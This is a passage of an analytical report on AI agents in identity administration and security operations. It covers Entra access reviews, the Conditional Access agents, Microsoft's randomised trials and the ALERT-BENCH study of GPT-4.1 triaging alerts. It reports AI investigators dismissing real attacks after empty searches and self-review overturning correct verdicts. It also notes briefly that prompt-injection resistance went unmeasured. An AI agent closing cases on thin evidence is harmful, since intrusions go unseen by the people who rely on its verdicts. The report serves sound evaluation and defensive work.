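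The system reads the last sign-in date only when the review begins. If Amina returns on 4 September and signs in every day, a reviewer who opens the list on 10 September will still see a recommendation to deny.

The recommendation also depends on Amina's phone. According to Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks*, the 30-day criterion covers non-interactive sign-ins, so if her phone keeps fetching her work email, the rule may treat her as active. Two people on identical leave could then get different recommendations because one switched off her phone.

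In Tom's case, the rule helps the intruder, because each time the intruder signs in, Tom looks more active. A language model could accurately write that Tom signs in every day, has an enabled account and works in the same department as the rest of the group. The Access Review Agent's seven signals did not include the account's risk level, so Tom's sign-ins could have counted towards approval even if Entra had flagged him as a risky user. A simple fixed rule that delays the decision on any risky user until somebody has investigated would help.

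Leah passes because her marketing work counts as activity in the tenant. If the review covered the payroll application instead of the group, the system would check when she last used that application and would probably recommend removing her. The intruder in Tom's account would still pass if he was using the application to read payslips.

A longer period would change some of the results. In a comment under a 2022 Microsoft post, a customer said 90 days suited some of his cases better, and the company replied that it planned to offer recommendations for longer periods. Francis (2023) also uses 90 days in *Step-by-step guide to identify inactive users by using Microsoft Entra ID Governance*, saying that an account inactive for that long is more likely to remain so. Amina would pass a 90-day test on 1 September but fail one in October. The longer period would also leave a former contractor's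 forgotten account open for two more months. Reviewers can tell from a personnel record whether someone is on leave or has left, but they cannot tell this from the length of inactivity alone.

### A new clerk's first day

Onboarding depends on the same records. In Entra, an administrator can set up lifecycle workflows, which run a fixed list of tasks when somebody joins, changes jobs or leaves. A workflow for a new payroll clerk might add her to the payroll group on her start date and send her manager a message. Microsoft says Security Copilot can help write workflows, compare their versions and find out why a run failed.

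This seems a good use of a language model, because an administrator can read and test the draft before it affects anyone. Once the workflow is running, it treats every clerk with the same record the same way. An agent that worked out each clerk's access from scratch might give two people in the same job different permissions, and an auditor would have trouble explaining why. A mistake in an approved workflow will affect every later clerk, but the administrator can find and correct it in one place.

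An access package gives every clerk the same approved access, but it needs an owner who updates it when the job changes. Otherwise people will request extra access one item at a time, and they may still have it years later.

Managers often prefer to make a quicker request, such as "Give Sam the same access as Priya." Suppose Priya belongs to 14 groups. Her payroll job requires eight of them, four come from her previous job, one comes from a project that ended last year, and one makes her eligible to become a User Administrator. An assistant that follows the instruction exactly adds Sam to six groups he doesn't need, including the one that makes him eligible for an administrative role.

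The next access review may not catch this. Microsoft says its recommendations can use peer comparison, which recommends denial when somebody's access differs from that of others in the same reporting structure. After the copying, Sam's access matches Priya's, so each makes the other look normal. The manager could instead ask the assistant to compare Priya's groups with the payroll package and list the six that differ. Sam would receive the package, and the manager would have to give a reason for anything else. (She might also notice that Priya no longer needs those six groups.)

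### First credentials

The clerk needs a credential to sign in, traditionally a temporary password. According to *Week in brief* (2026), Microsoft is letting users register a passkey or another passwordless method first, in a rollout from October 2026 to February 2027. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a device or in a password manager. It works only with the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page can't capture it as it could a password.

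A passkey protects whoever registers it, so a thief who persuades the help desk that he is a new clerk gets a credential that is hard to phish, and the real clerk gets locked out. The organisation should check the clerk's identity before registration, perhaps by having her manager confirm her in person against the hiring record. An assistant can explain how to set up the passkey, but it shouldn't judge from a conversation whether the person asking is the clerk.

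The table below divides the work on this basis. Microsoft takes a similar approach to its own AI agents, surrounding "non-deterministic intelligence with deterministic controls" (Help Net Security, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job*, 2026).

| Onboarding step | What a fixed rule should do | Where a language model can help |
|---|---|---|
| Assign groups | Match department and job code to an approved package | Suggest a package for an unfamiliar job title |
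| Issue the first credential | Require a completed identity check | Answer questions about setup |
| Apply sign-in policies | Calculate which policies cover the account | Explain the result to an administrator |
| End access on departure | Disable the account and end its sessions on the recorded date | Summarise tasks that failed |

Fixed rules still need correct data. If the personnel department enters the wrong leaving date, a workflow will always disable the account on the wrong day, but an administrator can trace the error to one field.

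### Is the new clerk covered?

Many Conditional Access policies apply to particular groups. Suppose a policy requires a second factor from everyone in the All Staff group, and a rule adds only permanent employees to that group. If the new clerk is a contractor, she isn't added and can sign in with a password alone. Her sign-in works, so neither she nor the help desk has any reason to report a problem.

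An administrator can check her account with Microsoft's What If tool. According to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), the tool shows which policies will apply to a specific user, given an application and conditions such as location. It calculates this from existing rules, so a language model would add little except a more readable explanation. But the administrator still has to think of checking, and an agent that searches for omissions can help with that.

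Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent makes that search every day. According to Microsoft, it reads the existing policies and checks whether they cover the users, applications and agent identities added in the past day. It compares any gaps with its earlier suggestions to avoid repeating them. It takes account of any instructions the administrator has written, such as an exception for emergency accounts, before it creates a policy or suggests a change.

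In the contractor's case, the agent could suggest adding her to the policy that requires a second factor. It can also suggest blocking older sign-in methods, requiring managed devices, or making high-risk users change their passwords. It checks for policies with too many exceptions, which leave gaps, and for policies with no exceptions, which could lock everyone out. If two policies differ by no more than two conditions or controls, it may suggest combining them.

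The agent also reads data from Microsoft's other products. If Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, protects the finance team's mobile apps but no sign-in policy requires those apps, the agent can propose one. By July 2026, some of its suggestions also used data from Defender, according to Entra Diff's *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026).

Each run covers at most 300 users and 150 applications. If a retailer creates 400 accounts for seasonal staff in one day, at least 100 will go unexamined in that run, and the next day's run looks at new accounts from the next 24 hours. Prakash says the agent still flags missing baseline policies in tenants that exceed the limit. But a baseline policy might exist and simply leave out some of the seasonal staff. The retailer should compare its full list of new accounts with the policies' coverage. (Microsoft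 has tested the agent in a trial, in which administrators spotted more than 200% more missing baseline policies, as ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* reports.)

### From report-only to enforcement

If a report-only policy would have blocked 40 people in the warehouse yesterday, administrators can find out why before enforcing it. They can also require approval before the agent creates even a report-only policy.

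A clean report doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Amina won't appear in it if she doesn't sign in during the trial, and neither will an accountant who uses an old application only at the end of the quarter. The report also can't show whether someone required to use a passkey would have been able to. While the policy is in report-only mode, it doesn't protect anyone.

Microsoft therefore offers a phased rollout. Prakash describes five phases that start with small, low-risk groups and expand, with an automatic pause if the policy has unexpected effects on users. Administrators can edit the groups and the timetable before the rollout begins. The rollout creates a new policy "in an enabled state", according to the agent's screen as reproduced in *Optimize Conditional Access Agent in Entra to Fix Security Blind Spots*. So an administrator who starts the rollout has left report-only mode, even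 though the policy affects only a few people at first.

The rollout begins with the groups whose sign-ins the policy will affect least. This limits early damage, but a first phase with few problems is weak evidence that the last phase will go well. If office staff with new laptops go first and warehouse workers with shared devices go last, most of the problems may appear in the final phase. An administrator could find problems sooner by adding a few warehouse workers to an early phase.

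Organisations that manage changes through ServiceNow, a system for tracking IT requests, can connect the agent to it. The agent then opens a change request for each new suggestion and can make the change automatically once someone approves the request. The approver needs to understand sign-in policies, because their approval may be the last human step before the change.

### Policies based on actual attacks

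Perception's Identity Risk Reduction Agent, in public preview since November 2026, reads data on how people sign in, which Conditional Access policies protect them and what risks Microsoft's security products have detected. It is separate from the Identity Risk Management Agent. Microsoft currently provides two playbooks for it.

In one playbook, the agent checks whether privileged users are ready for phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys before it recommends a policy that requires them. This check partly makes up for a weakness of report-only mode. If three of twelve administrators have no passkey, for example, the organisation can issue passkeys to those three before it enforces the policy.

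The other playbook starts with attacks that have already reached the tenant. When attackers target employees with device code phishing, in which a victim enters a code on a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly signs the attacker in, the agent checks which of those employees an existing policy protects and recommends a policy for the rest. It does the same for adversary-in-the-middle attacks, in which a fake site relays the victim's sign-in to the real one and steals the resulting session.

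Because the new policy starts in report-only mode, the two employees are still exposed to the same attack until somebody enforces the policy. Perception doesn't modify the customer's existing policies in this playbook, so a faulty exception in an old policy will remain unless an administrator finds and corrects it. The playbook also depends on Microsoft's detections, so if a seventh employee was targeted but no product detected the attack, the agent has nothing to start from in her case.

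## Do administrators work better with an AI assistant?

Microsoft employees designed and ran two randomised trials of the company's own AI tools with identity administrators, one of Security Copilot and one of the Conditional Access Optimization Agent. In both, administrators with the tool scored higher and finished sooner than those without it, but they still made many mistakes.

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the tool. If enough people take part, the two groups should otherwise be much alike, so the tool is the most likely explanation for a difference in their results. A comparison between companies that bought a tool and companies that didn't is weaker evidence, because the buyers may differ in many other ways.

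### Reading the sign-in log

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports results for 181 freelancers recruited through Upwork. About a third had a year or less of experience in identity management. All of them had read-only access to a simulated small organisation in the Entra and Intune admin centers, and half also had Security Copilot. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools, and a quarter of the group without Security Copilot said they had used an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT.

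Three of the tasks concerned sign-ins. In the first, subjects picked out which of seven listed users had signed in on a certain date with a compliant device, meaning one that meets the organisation's security rules. In the second, they named the Conditional Access policies that caused that day's failed sign-ins, along with the users and applications affected. In the third, they summarised one user's sign-ins for an administrator who had to solve that user's problem.

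| Sign-in tasks | With Security Copilot | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Picking users from a list (1 point) | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Two written answers (2 points) | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Total (3 points) | 1.80 | 1.23 |

The score for a written answer was the share of key facts it contained, so people with the assistant reported about twice as many key facts as people without it, but still left out about half. If Natasha had left out half the key facts in her summary of Karita's case, she might have mentioned the sign-in from Singapore but not the new phone.

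A person who ticked nobody on the list would have scored 0.71, because only two of the seven users had compliant devices and each user counted separately. The group without the assistant did barely better, scoring 0.74.

The other tasks concerned device policies and faulty devices. Over the whole test, the group with the assistant scored 6.97 out of 11 and the group without it scored 5.18. On four multiple-choice questions about policy settings, the assistant made no reliable difference to the score, and people who had it took 25% longer. Most of the delay came on the first question, so these people may still have been learning to use the assistant. It seems to help most when someone has to search through many records and write up what they contain, as Bono and Xu also conclude.

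### Four jobs with Conditional Access policies

A year later, in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested the agent that looks for gaps in a tenant's sign-in policies. They recruited 162 administrators, again through Upwork, and gave 79 of them access to the agent's suggestions. The 162 were more experienced than the earlier group, and 129 of them reported more than three years in identity management. They too worked in a simulated small organisation that they could view but not change.

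| Task | How the researchers scored it | With the agent | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two similar policies to merge | Half a point for each correct policy | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Find missing baseline policies | F1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Plan a phased rollout | Grade from a language model | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Add new users to an existing policy | One point or none | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Total (4 points) | | 2.66 | 1.80 |

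The agent made the biggest difference to the second task. Subjects received a complete list of baseline policies for Zero Trust, an approach to security that checks every access request instead of trusting people already inside the network, and had to say which ones the tenant lacked. With the agent, their F1 was still only 0.46. For example, if a tenant lacked 13 policies, an administrator who named 13 and got six right would score 0.46. She would leave seven gaps open and might create seven policies that the tenant already had.

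The group without the agent had an F1 of only 0.15, so low that many of them may have given up. They spent less than five minutes on the task, on average. Ticking every policy on the list could have scored higher, depending on how many were missing. With ten missing out of 40, it would give an F1 of 0.40. Bono and his co-authors say that people without the agent might judge a task too difficult and quickly abandon it. If administrators also give up at work, keeping them going is a real benefit of the agent, but an administrator with a whole afternoon for the job would probably score more than 0.15.

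Microsoft's customer e-book, *Security Copilot*, reports this result as "up to 204% more accurate". The arithmetic is right, since 0.46 is about three times 0.15, but a customer could hardly tell from the percentage that the higher score is below 0.5. ITPro's figure of more than 200% more missing policies found probably comes from the same task. If so, ITPro presents a rise in F1 as a rise in the number of policies found.

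The last task had a lenient scoring rule. Subjects earned the full point for naming the correct policy and at least half of the users who belonged in it. If ten new contractors were missing from the policy that requires a second factor, an administrator who added only five of them would get full marks, and the other five would stay outside the policy. So 76% of the subjects with the agent named the correct policy and at least half of the users, but how many named all of the users is unknown.

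The paper contains two different marking schemes for the phased rollout. In the main text, the subject's reasons count for a fifth of the marks, and safety and rollback for a twentieth. The appendix awards marks only for naming valid groups and ordering them sensibly. Both schemes assume the five-phase pattern that the agent follows, so a subject who copied the agent's plan should have done well, whether or not it was the best plan for the tenant.

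### How much time did they save?

Administrators with the agent finished 43% faster at equal accuracy. To get this figure, the researchers estimated how long the group without the agent would have needed to do as well as the group with it. They didn't simply compare the two groups' times, because someone who guesses can finish very quickly. Bono and Xu used the same three-step method.

1. Take everyone in the group without the tool, and fit a straight line that predicts their time from their score: minutes = α + β × score.
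2. Put the average score of the group with the tool into that equation. The result is the time the first group would supposedly have needed to reach that score.
3. Subtract the time that the group with the tool really took.

In the Conditional Access trial, people without the agent took 61.86 minutes on average and scored 1.80. People with it took 40.40 minutes and scored 2.66. That is a saving of 35% before any adjustment. To get from there to 43%, the line must have predicted a time of about 71 minutes for a score of 2.66:

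40.40 ÷ (1 − 0.43) ≈ 70.9 minutes

The last nine minutes or so are a fairly uncertain estimate, because the line compares slow people with fast people instead of measuring what the same person does with more time. A skilled administrator may be both quick and accurate, while a beginner may take an hour and still be wrong. In the Security Copilot trial, the people without the assistant who spent longest on the multiple-choice questions tended to score lower, so the same kind of line would predict that people could raise their scores on that task by hurrying.

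For two of the policy tasks, the researchers compared only the people who had answered correctly. Finding the policies to merge took 13 minutes with the agent and 33 without it, and adding the new users took 9 minutes with it and 17 without. These figures are easier to understand, but the groups being compared are no longer random. Only about half of the people without the agent added the new users correctly, and those who did may have been more able or more patient than the average subject.

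The unadjusted 35% is the safest figure for the whole test. It is still a large saving, though some of it might disappear on the job. The researchers paid the most to subjects who were both fast and accurate, and no subject's answer could lock anybody out. An administrator about to enforce a policy on 3,000 colleagues has good reason to spend longer checking it.

People's own estimates of time saved are less reliable than measurements. Security Copilot's measured saving was about 18 minutes, but nearly two thirds of its users thought they had saved more than 20 minutes, and 42% thought they had saved more than 30. All of them said they would want it the next time. An organisation that judges a pilot by staff estimates of time saved should expect those estimates to be too high.

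### Would the results hold in a real tenant?

The freelancers didn't know the organisation they were looking at. An employee of the cosmetics company would know that Phil tests products for two divisions, and she might have saved queries for her monthly jobs. She would probably do better without an AI tool than the freelancers did, so the tool would help her less. Bono and colleagues argue that this is less of a concern than it seems, because experience made no significant difference to most of their results. But they were comparing freelancers with other freelancers, whose years of experience in other organisations' tenants wouldn't have taught them what Phil does.

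The small size of the simulated tenants could instead have reduced the agent's measured benefit. The researchers suggest that the agent helped relatively little with merging policies because people could find the overlap among so few by hand. In a tenant with 200 policies, the agent might save far more work, but it might also make more mistakes, and its limit of 300 users per run would start to matter. Neither trial can show how well the agent would do in a tenant that large.

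The two groups in the Conditional Access trial also differed in experience. All five people with less than a year in the field were in the group with the agent, while 20 of the 28 with one to three years were in the group without it. This seems a minor problem, because the researchers allowed for it in the one task where experience affected accuracy, and they say the result would have held anyway.

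The grading is a bigger problem. A language model marked the written answers about sign-ins by checking which key facts they contained, and it did not deduct marks for false statements. The summary of Karita's case would have earned marks for the Singapore sign-in and the mailbox rule, and lost none for the claim that a phishing attack had stolen her password. People with the assistant included more true statements, but the trial can't show whether they also included more false ones.

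Neither trial counted harmful mistakes separately. F1 treats a missing policy for administrators the same as a missing policy for guests. A proposal that would lock out the emergency-access accounts could count as one ordinary error, or not be scored at all. For a tool that advises on who gets access, a count of such errors would be more useful than a more precise average score.

The Conditional Access researchers say they didn't measure overreliance, meaning accepting the agent's suggestions without enough checking. They also give no score for the agent working alone. If its suggestions would have earned, say, 3.2 points out of 4, the administrators made the result worse by ignoring good advice, but if the suggestions would have earned only 2.2, the administrators improved on them. An organisation deciding how closely people should supervise the agent would want to know which happened.

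All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells both products. But they published the low scores along with the high ones, and they let the comparison groups use rival AI tools, which probably made Microsoft's products look less useful. The results describe the products as they were in 2024 and 2025, and newer versions may do better.

### Security analysts

Microsoft's first trial of this kind involved security analysts instead of administrators. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, tested 147 professionals and 149 novices on two simulated attacks. One involved ransomware. In the other, an intruder took over a mailbox, created a rule in it and sent fraudulent emails, much like the thief in Karita's account.

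The professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions with the assistant and 9.07 without it, a gain of 7%. Most of the gain came from questions about the attackers' scripts. On questions about how to respond to the attack, the assistant made no real difference to their accuracy and slowed them by 26%. The researchers attribute the delay partly to the assistant's loading time, which was often more than 20 seconds. Over the whole test, the professionals were 23% faster with the assistant at equal accuracy. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a summary for customers, calls the results "astounding", which seems too strong.

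Novices gained much more. Their score rose from 7.15 to 9.67, so a novice with the assistant did slightly better on average than a professional without it. The researchers warn against expecting the same result at work, because they chose tasks that closely matched the assistant's functions. In a real investigation, an administrator first has to work out what to ask. The professionals also lacked their usual tools.

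The written summaries in this trial give another reason to be careful with scores based on key facts. Subjects could paste in a summary that the assistant had written, and a language model then checked the result for 15 facts. The average results were:

| | With the assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 6.95 of 15 | 4.67 of 15 |
| Novices | 10.61 of 15 | 5.89 of 15 |

The novices scored higher than the professionals in both columns, probably because they pasted in everything, while the professionals wrote shorter summaries or were readier to cut material they thought unimportant. The novices are unlikely to have understood the attacks better. The researchers also say that they didn't ask the grading model to look for claims without support in the evidence, so false statements didn't lower the scores here either.

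These novices misjudged their time even more than the administrators did. They thought the assistant had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the novices without it took only five minutes longer. As the researchers point out, many of the novices without it gave up early, so the true saving was probably more than five minutes.

### The phishing queue

The largest number in Microsoft's publicity comes from a trial of an agent that sorts emails staff have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it.

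He had 167 analysts sort 25 emails each. One group worked through them in random order with no AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved.

The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts examined all 25 emails and took about as long as the analysts without the agent. In normal use, the product closes every email it considers harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono therefore calculated the figure of 6.5 afterwards, using the analysts' results on the emails the agent had flagged to work out how productive they would have been if they had examined only those.

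Bono attributes 83% of the gain to that filter and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. In the original sample, 11 of 93 emails were malicious. If an agent removes every harmless email and no malicious ones, the share of attacks in the queue rises to 100%, an increase by a factor of 93 ÷ 11 ≈ 8.5. The final figure is lower than 8.5 because analysts with the agent spent longer on each malicious email.

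The agent made no mistakes on those 93 emails, which was lucky. When Bono assumed that it had a precision and a recall of 80%, and that a fifth of the emails were malicious, the gain fell from 6.5 times to 3.1 times. An agent with 80% recall also closes one attack in five before any analyst sees it. With an agent like that, Bono's calculation has the analysts catching 70% of the attacks, against 79% for analysts on their own, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. (Analysts who saw a wrong all-clear from the agent were also likelier to miss the attack themselves.)

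Microsoft advertises this result as "550% faster malicious email detection", and Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations* reported a similar claim. Neither mentions that the gain comes mainly from emails nobody reads. An identity team could get a similar increase, with a similar risk, by letting an agent dismiss most users flagged as risky. The time saved may well be worth that risk if the agent rarely misses an attack, but then the agent's recall matters much more than the analysts' speed.

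### What happened at real companies

A trial with simulated data can't show what happens when people use a tool for months in their own jobs. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) looked at data from organisations that had adopted Microsoft's AI tools. Adoption was associated with fewer alerts per security incident, fewer reopened incidents, and less time spent classifying data-loss alerts and resolving conflicts between device policies.

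They describe these findings as associations and say that factors they couldn't observe prevent a firm conclusion about cause. Suppose a bank buys Security Copilot in January and hires four experienced analysts in February. If the bank reopens fewer incidents by April, the data alone can't show whether the assistant or the new analysts caused the drop. Companies that adopt new tools early may already have better security teams.

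The e-book for customers omits this caution. It says that studies from live operations show the agents "deliver immediate, integrated value", and lists among the outcomes a 68% lower probability that an incident is reopened and a 30% shorter time to resolve incidents. The 30% figure also comes from comparing organisations that had adopted the assistant with others that hadn't.

Some of the measures are ambiguous even if the tools did cause the change. A team may reopen fewer incidents because its analysts closed them correctly, or because they trusted a fluent summary too readily and never rechecked the incident. In the second case, an intruder could still be in the system, but the drop in reopened incidents would count as a success. None of the four measures concerns a decision about a person's access, so they provide little evidence about role reviews or onboarding.

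### Evidence from outside Microsoft

No outside team appears to have repeated either identity trial or run a similar one with a rival's product. The independent studies mostly involve security analysts, and they describe how people use AI more than they measure how much it helps.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built for a working SOC. They took jobs there as analysts while they watched how the staff used it, which gives a much more realistic picture than a two-hour test on Upwork. But the researchers were studying their own tool, and they had no comparable group of analysts working without it, so they couldn't measure how much it improved the work.

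The paper also summarises earlier research. In one study, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months, mainly to make sense of technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. In a second study, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained false statements. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. These findings agree with the sign-in results in Microsoft's own trial, where people with the assistant gave fuller answers that still lacked half the key facts. The second study also reported false statements, which Microsoft's graders didn't look for.

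Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools that help analysts deal with alerts and found that few had tested a tool in real operations. They list a Microsoft trial of Security Copilot among the stronger evidence, but class it with vendors' studies and preprints rather than with peer-reviewed trials of working analysts. For tools built on language models, they recommend measuring how often the tool makes things up, how much time it saves, how heavy the work feels, and how well it resists prompt injection (text an attacker puts in the data to pass as an instruction). Microsoft measured time in its trials with administrators, and in the Security Copilot trial it also asked participants how draining the work was. Neither trial measured invented statements or resistance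 to prompt injection.

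## How often does an AI investigator reach the wrong verdict, and why?

Microsoft's trials scored administrators who used AI, so the trials didn't measure how often an AI agent is wrong when it works alone. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers, from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model investigate the same alerts by five methods. The model dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the alerts that came from an attack, depending on the method. It missed 3.1% with a sixth method, which the researchers designed after studying these failures.

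### The same model, five methods

ALERT-BENCH tests alert triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on. It uses logs recorded over four days, during which an intruder attacked the network. The researchers replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source system that collects logs and raises alerts, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity.

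The model started each case with only the alert. It had to decide what else to look up, search the logs through an MCP connection, and finish with a verdict to dismiss or escalate.

| Method | How the model worked | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Made a few searches, then gave a verdict | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigated, criticised its own verdict and revised it | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
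| ReAct | Chose each search after seeing the last result | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Ran three ReAct investigations and took the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigated, wrote and answered checking questions, then revised | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

(The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other numbers in the paper.)

False alarms were much rarer than missed attacks. The published scores imply that Direct-Prompt escalated only one harmless alert. It therefore judged 92.6% of all alerts correctly, even though it missed two in five attacks.

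More computation didn't help. CoVe missed the most attacks, even though it used over six times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token.

The five methods also missed different attacks. At least one method caught 199 of the 225 attacks, and all five missed the other 26. So the logs usually contained enough for GPT-4.1 to recognise an attack, and much of the problem lay in how it searched and reasoned. If a SOC ran all five methods and escalated whatever any of them flagged, its analysts would receive 143 harmless alerts along with the 199 attacks.

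### When a search finds nothing

The model usually dismissed an attack when its searches returned no records. With ReAct, it dismissed 98.6% of these attacks, compared with 30.3% of attacks for which at least one search returned a record. With Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. For harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by less than three percentage points.

Across the five methods, the model correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attacks after finding no records. Attacks made up about 18% of these dismissals, the same share as in the whole sample. An alert that the model dismissed after finding nothing was therefore as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

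An empty search can be good evidence, but only if the search would probably have found something had there been an attack. Suppose a search finds traces of nine attacks in ten and never returns anything for a harmless alert. If an alert has an 18% chance of being an attack, an empty result should lower that chance to about 2%:

0.18 × 0.1 ÷ (0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If the search could not have found the attack at all, the chance stays at 18%.

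A search of the sign-in log with the wrong time window is useless in exactly this way. Entra flagged Karita's account at 11:30, but the sign-in from Singapore happened at 08:47. Suppose an agent searches her sign-ins from 10:30 to 12:30 and finds nothing suspicious. It then searches the audit log and her mailbox records for the same two hours. It misses the new phone from 09:12 and the mailbox rule from 09:20, so it now has three empty results that seem to confirm one another. In fact, all three come from one mistake about the time. (A query on the wrong table or field can produce the same false reassurance.)

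ALERT-BENCH suggests that an agent in this position would probably close the case. With ReAct, the model escalated 86.5% of attacks when all its searches returned results, but only 11.9% after two searches returned nothing.

The empty searches may not have caused all these errors, because some attacks may leave fewer records and also be harder to recognise. But when at least one search returned records, ReAct and Direct-Prompt escalated similar shares of attacks, 69.7% and 72.4% respectively. The published rates imply that ReAct found no records for 70 of the attacks and Direct-Prompt for 55, which helps to explain why ReAct missed more.

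### When the model checks its own verdict

Self-Refine and CoVe both have the model review its verdict before the case ends. In both, the review did more harm than good.

| | Verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 95 | 16 | 79 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
| CoVe | 157 | 25 | 132 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine mainly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. CoVe caused the model to miss attacks it had already caught, and the number it correctly escalated fell from 121 before the review to 67 afterwards.

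About nine in ten verdicts were right before the review, so some harm was to be expected. Changing verdicts at random would have overturned nearly ten correct verdicts for each wrong one it corrected. The reviews overturned about five for each one they corrected, which is better than chance but still much worse than no review.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model reached the opposite conclusion without retrieving any new record. It reread the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in its context. An administrator who asks an assistant "Are you sure?" is requesting much the same review. Natasha would probably learn more by asking for a search the assistant hasn't run, such as all of Karita's sign-ins since Monday.

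### Closing a case on less evidence

It would make sense for an agent to investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, because an analyst may catch a mistaken escalation but may never look at a dismissed alert. GPT-4.1 didn't do this with any of the five methods. The number of searches it ran before dismissing and before escalating differed by at most 25%, and not always in the same direction.

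With four of the methods, the model made fewer successful searches (those that returned records) before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Harmless activity may leave fewer related records to find, which could explain part of the gap. But none of the methods required the model to search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert.

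### Four roles instead of one

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the investigation among four roles:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to look up. After at most five searches, it must commit to a verdict and cite the records that support it.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches and writes the results in a shared ledger. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed. No role can alter earlier entries in the ledger.
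3. The Adversary, a language model, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge, also a language model, compares the verdict and the objection with the evidence. It can escalate the alert, dismiss it or order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. It may dismiss an alert only if the evidence shows a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing the case.

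In one of the paper's examples, an alert reported a successful login to an email account by a user called rebecca.blake from an internal address. The Strategist found seven logins from that address in three minutes, decided this looked like a script, and proposed escalating the alert with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that an email program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

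On the full sample of 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. Since 18.0% of the alerts were attacks, a perfect investigator would have escalated almost as many as AIDA did. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

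### Which part of AIDA made the difference?

The division into roles probably explains less of this improvement than one would expect from the design. With GPT-4.1, AIDA settled every case in a single round. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. It never reversed a proposal to dismiss a real attack, so AIDA's low rate of missed attacks came from the Strategist's own verdicts.

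The researchers also tested AIDA with some roles removed, using 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50 attacks and raised 5 false alarms. The full system also caught 50, with 1 false alarm, but used more than five times as many tokens. The difference in F1, 0.917 against 0.952, could be due to chance. When the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge, the system raised 9 false alarms, and the resulting drop in F1 was statistically reliable.

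Much of the gain may come from the Strategist's written instructions. They tell the model that missing an attack is worse than escalating a harmless alert. They also tell it to try other time windows and search terms when a search returns little, and to escalate when the alert itself contains traces of an attacker's tool, even if no other record supports it. A SOC could give similar instructions to a simpler agent at much lower cost. Running Direct-Prompt with the Strategist's instructions would show how well that works.

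The choice of model matters too. On the same 300 alerts, AIDA scored an F1 of 0.952 with both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model. It scored 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as the Qwen model, and 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B.

### Few attacks on accounts

The results mainly cover one kind of attack, the probing of websites. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from a program guessing the addresses of hidden pages on a website, and 94 came from a scan for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. AIDA caught 217 of these 220. Of the other five, three involved scans for network services and two involved a user gaining administrative power on a computer. AIDA missed four of them, but five cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

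The sample included 433 alerts about successful email logins, all of them harmless, so a program that dismissed every login would have got all 433 right. The test therefore can't show whether AIDA can tell a stolen session from a genuine one, which was Natasha's problem. Karita's case had no failed logins either, so the Adversary's argument about rebecca.blake could have helped to clear a thief who was using the bank's own network.

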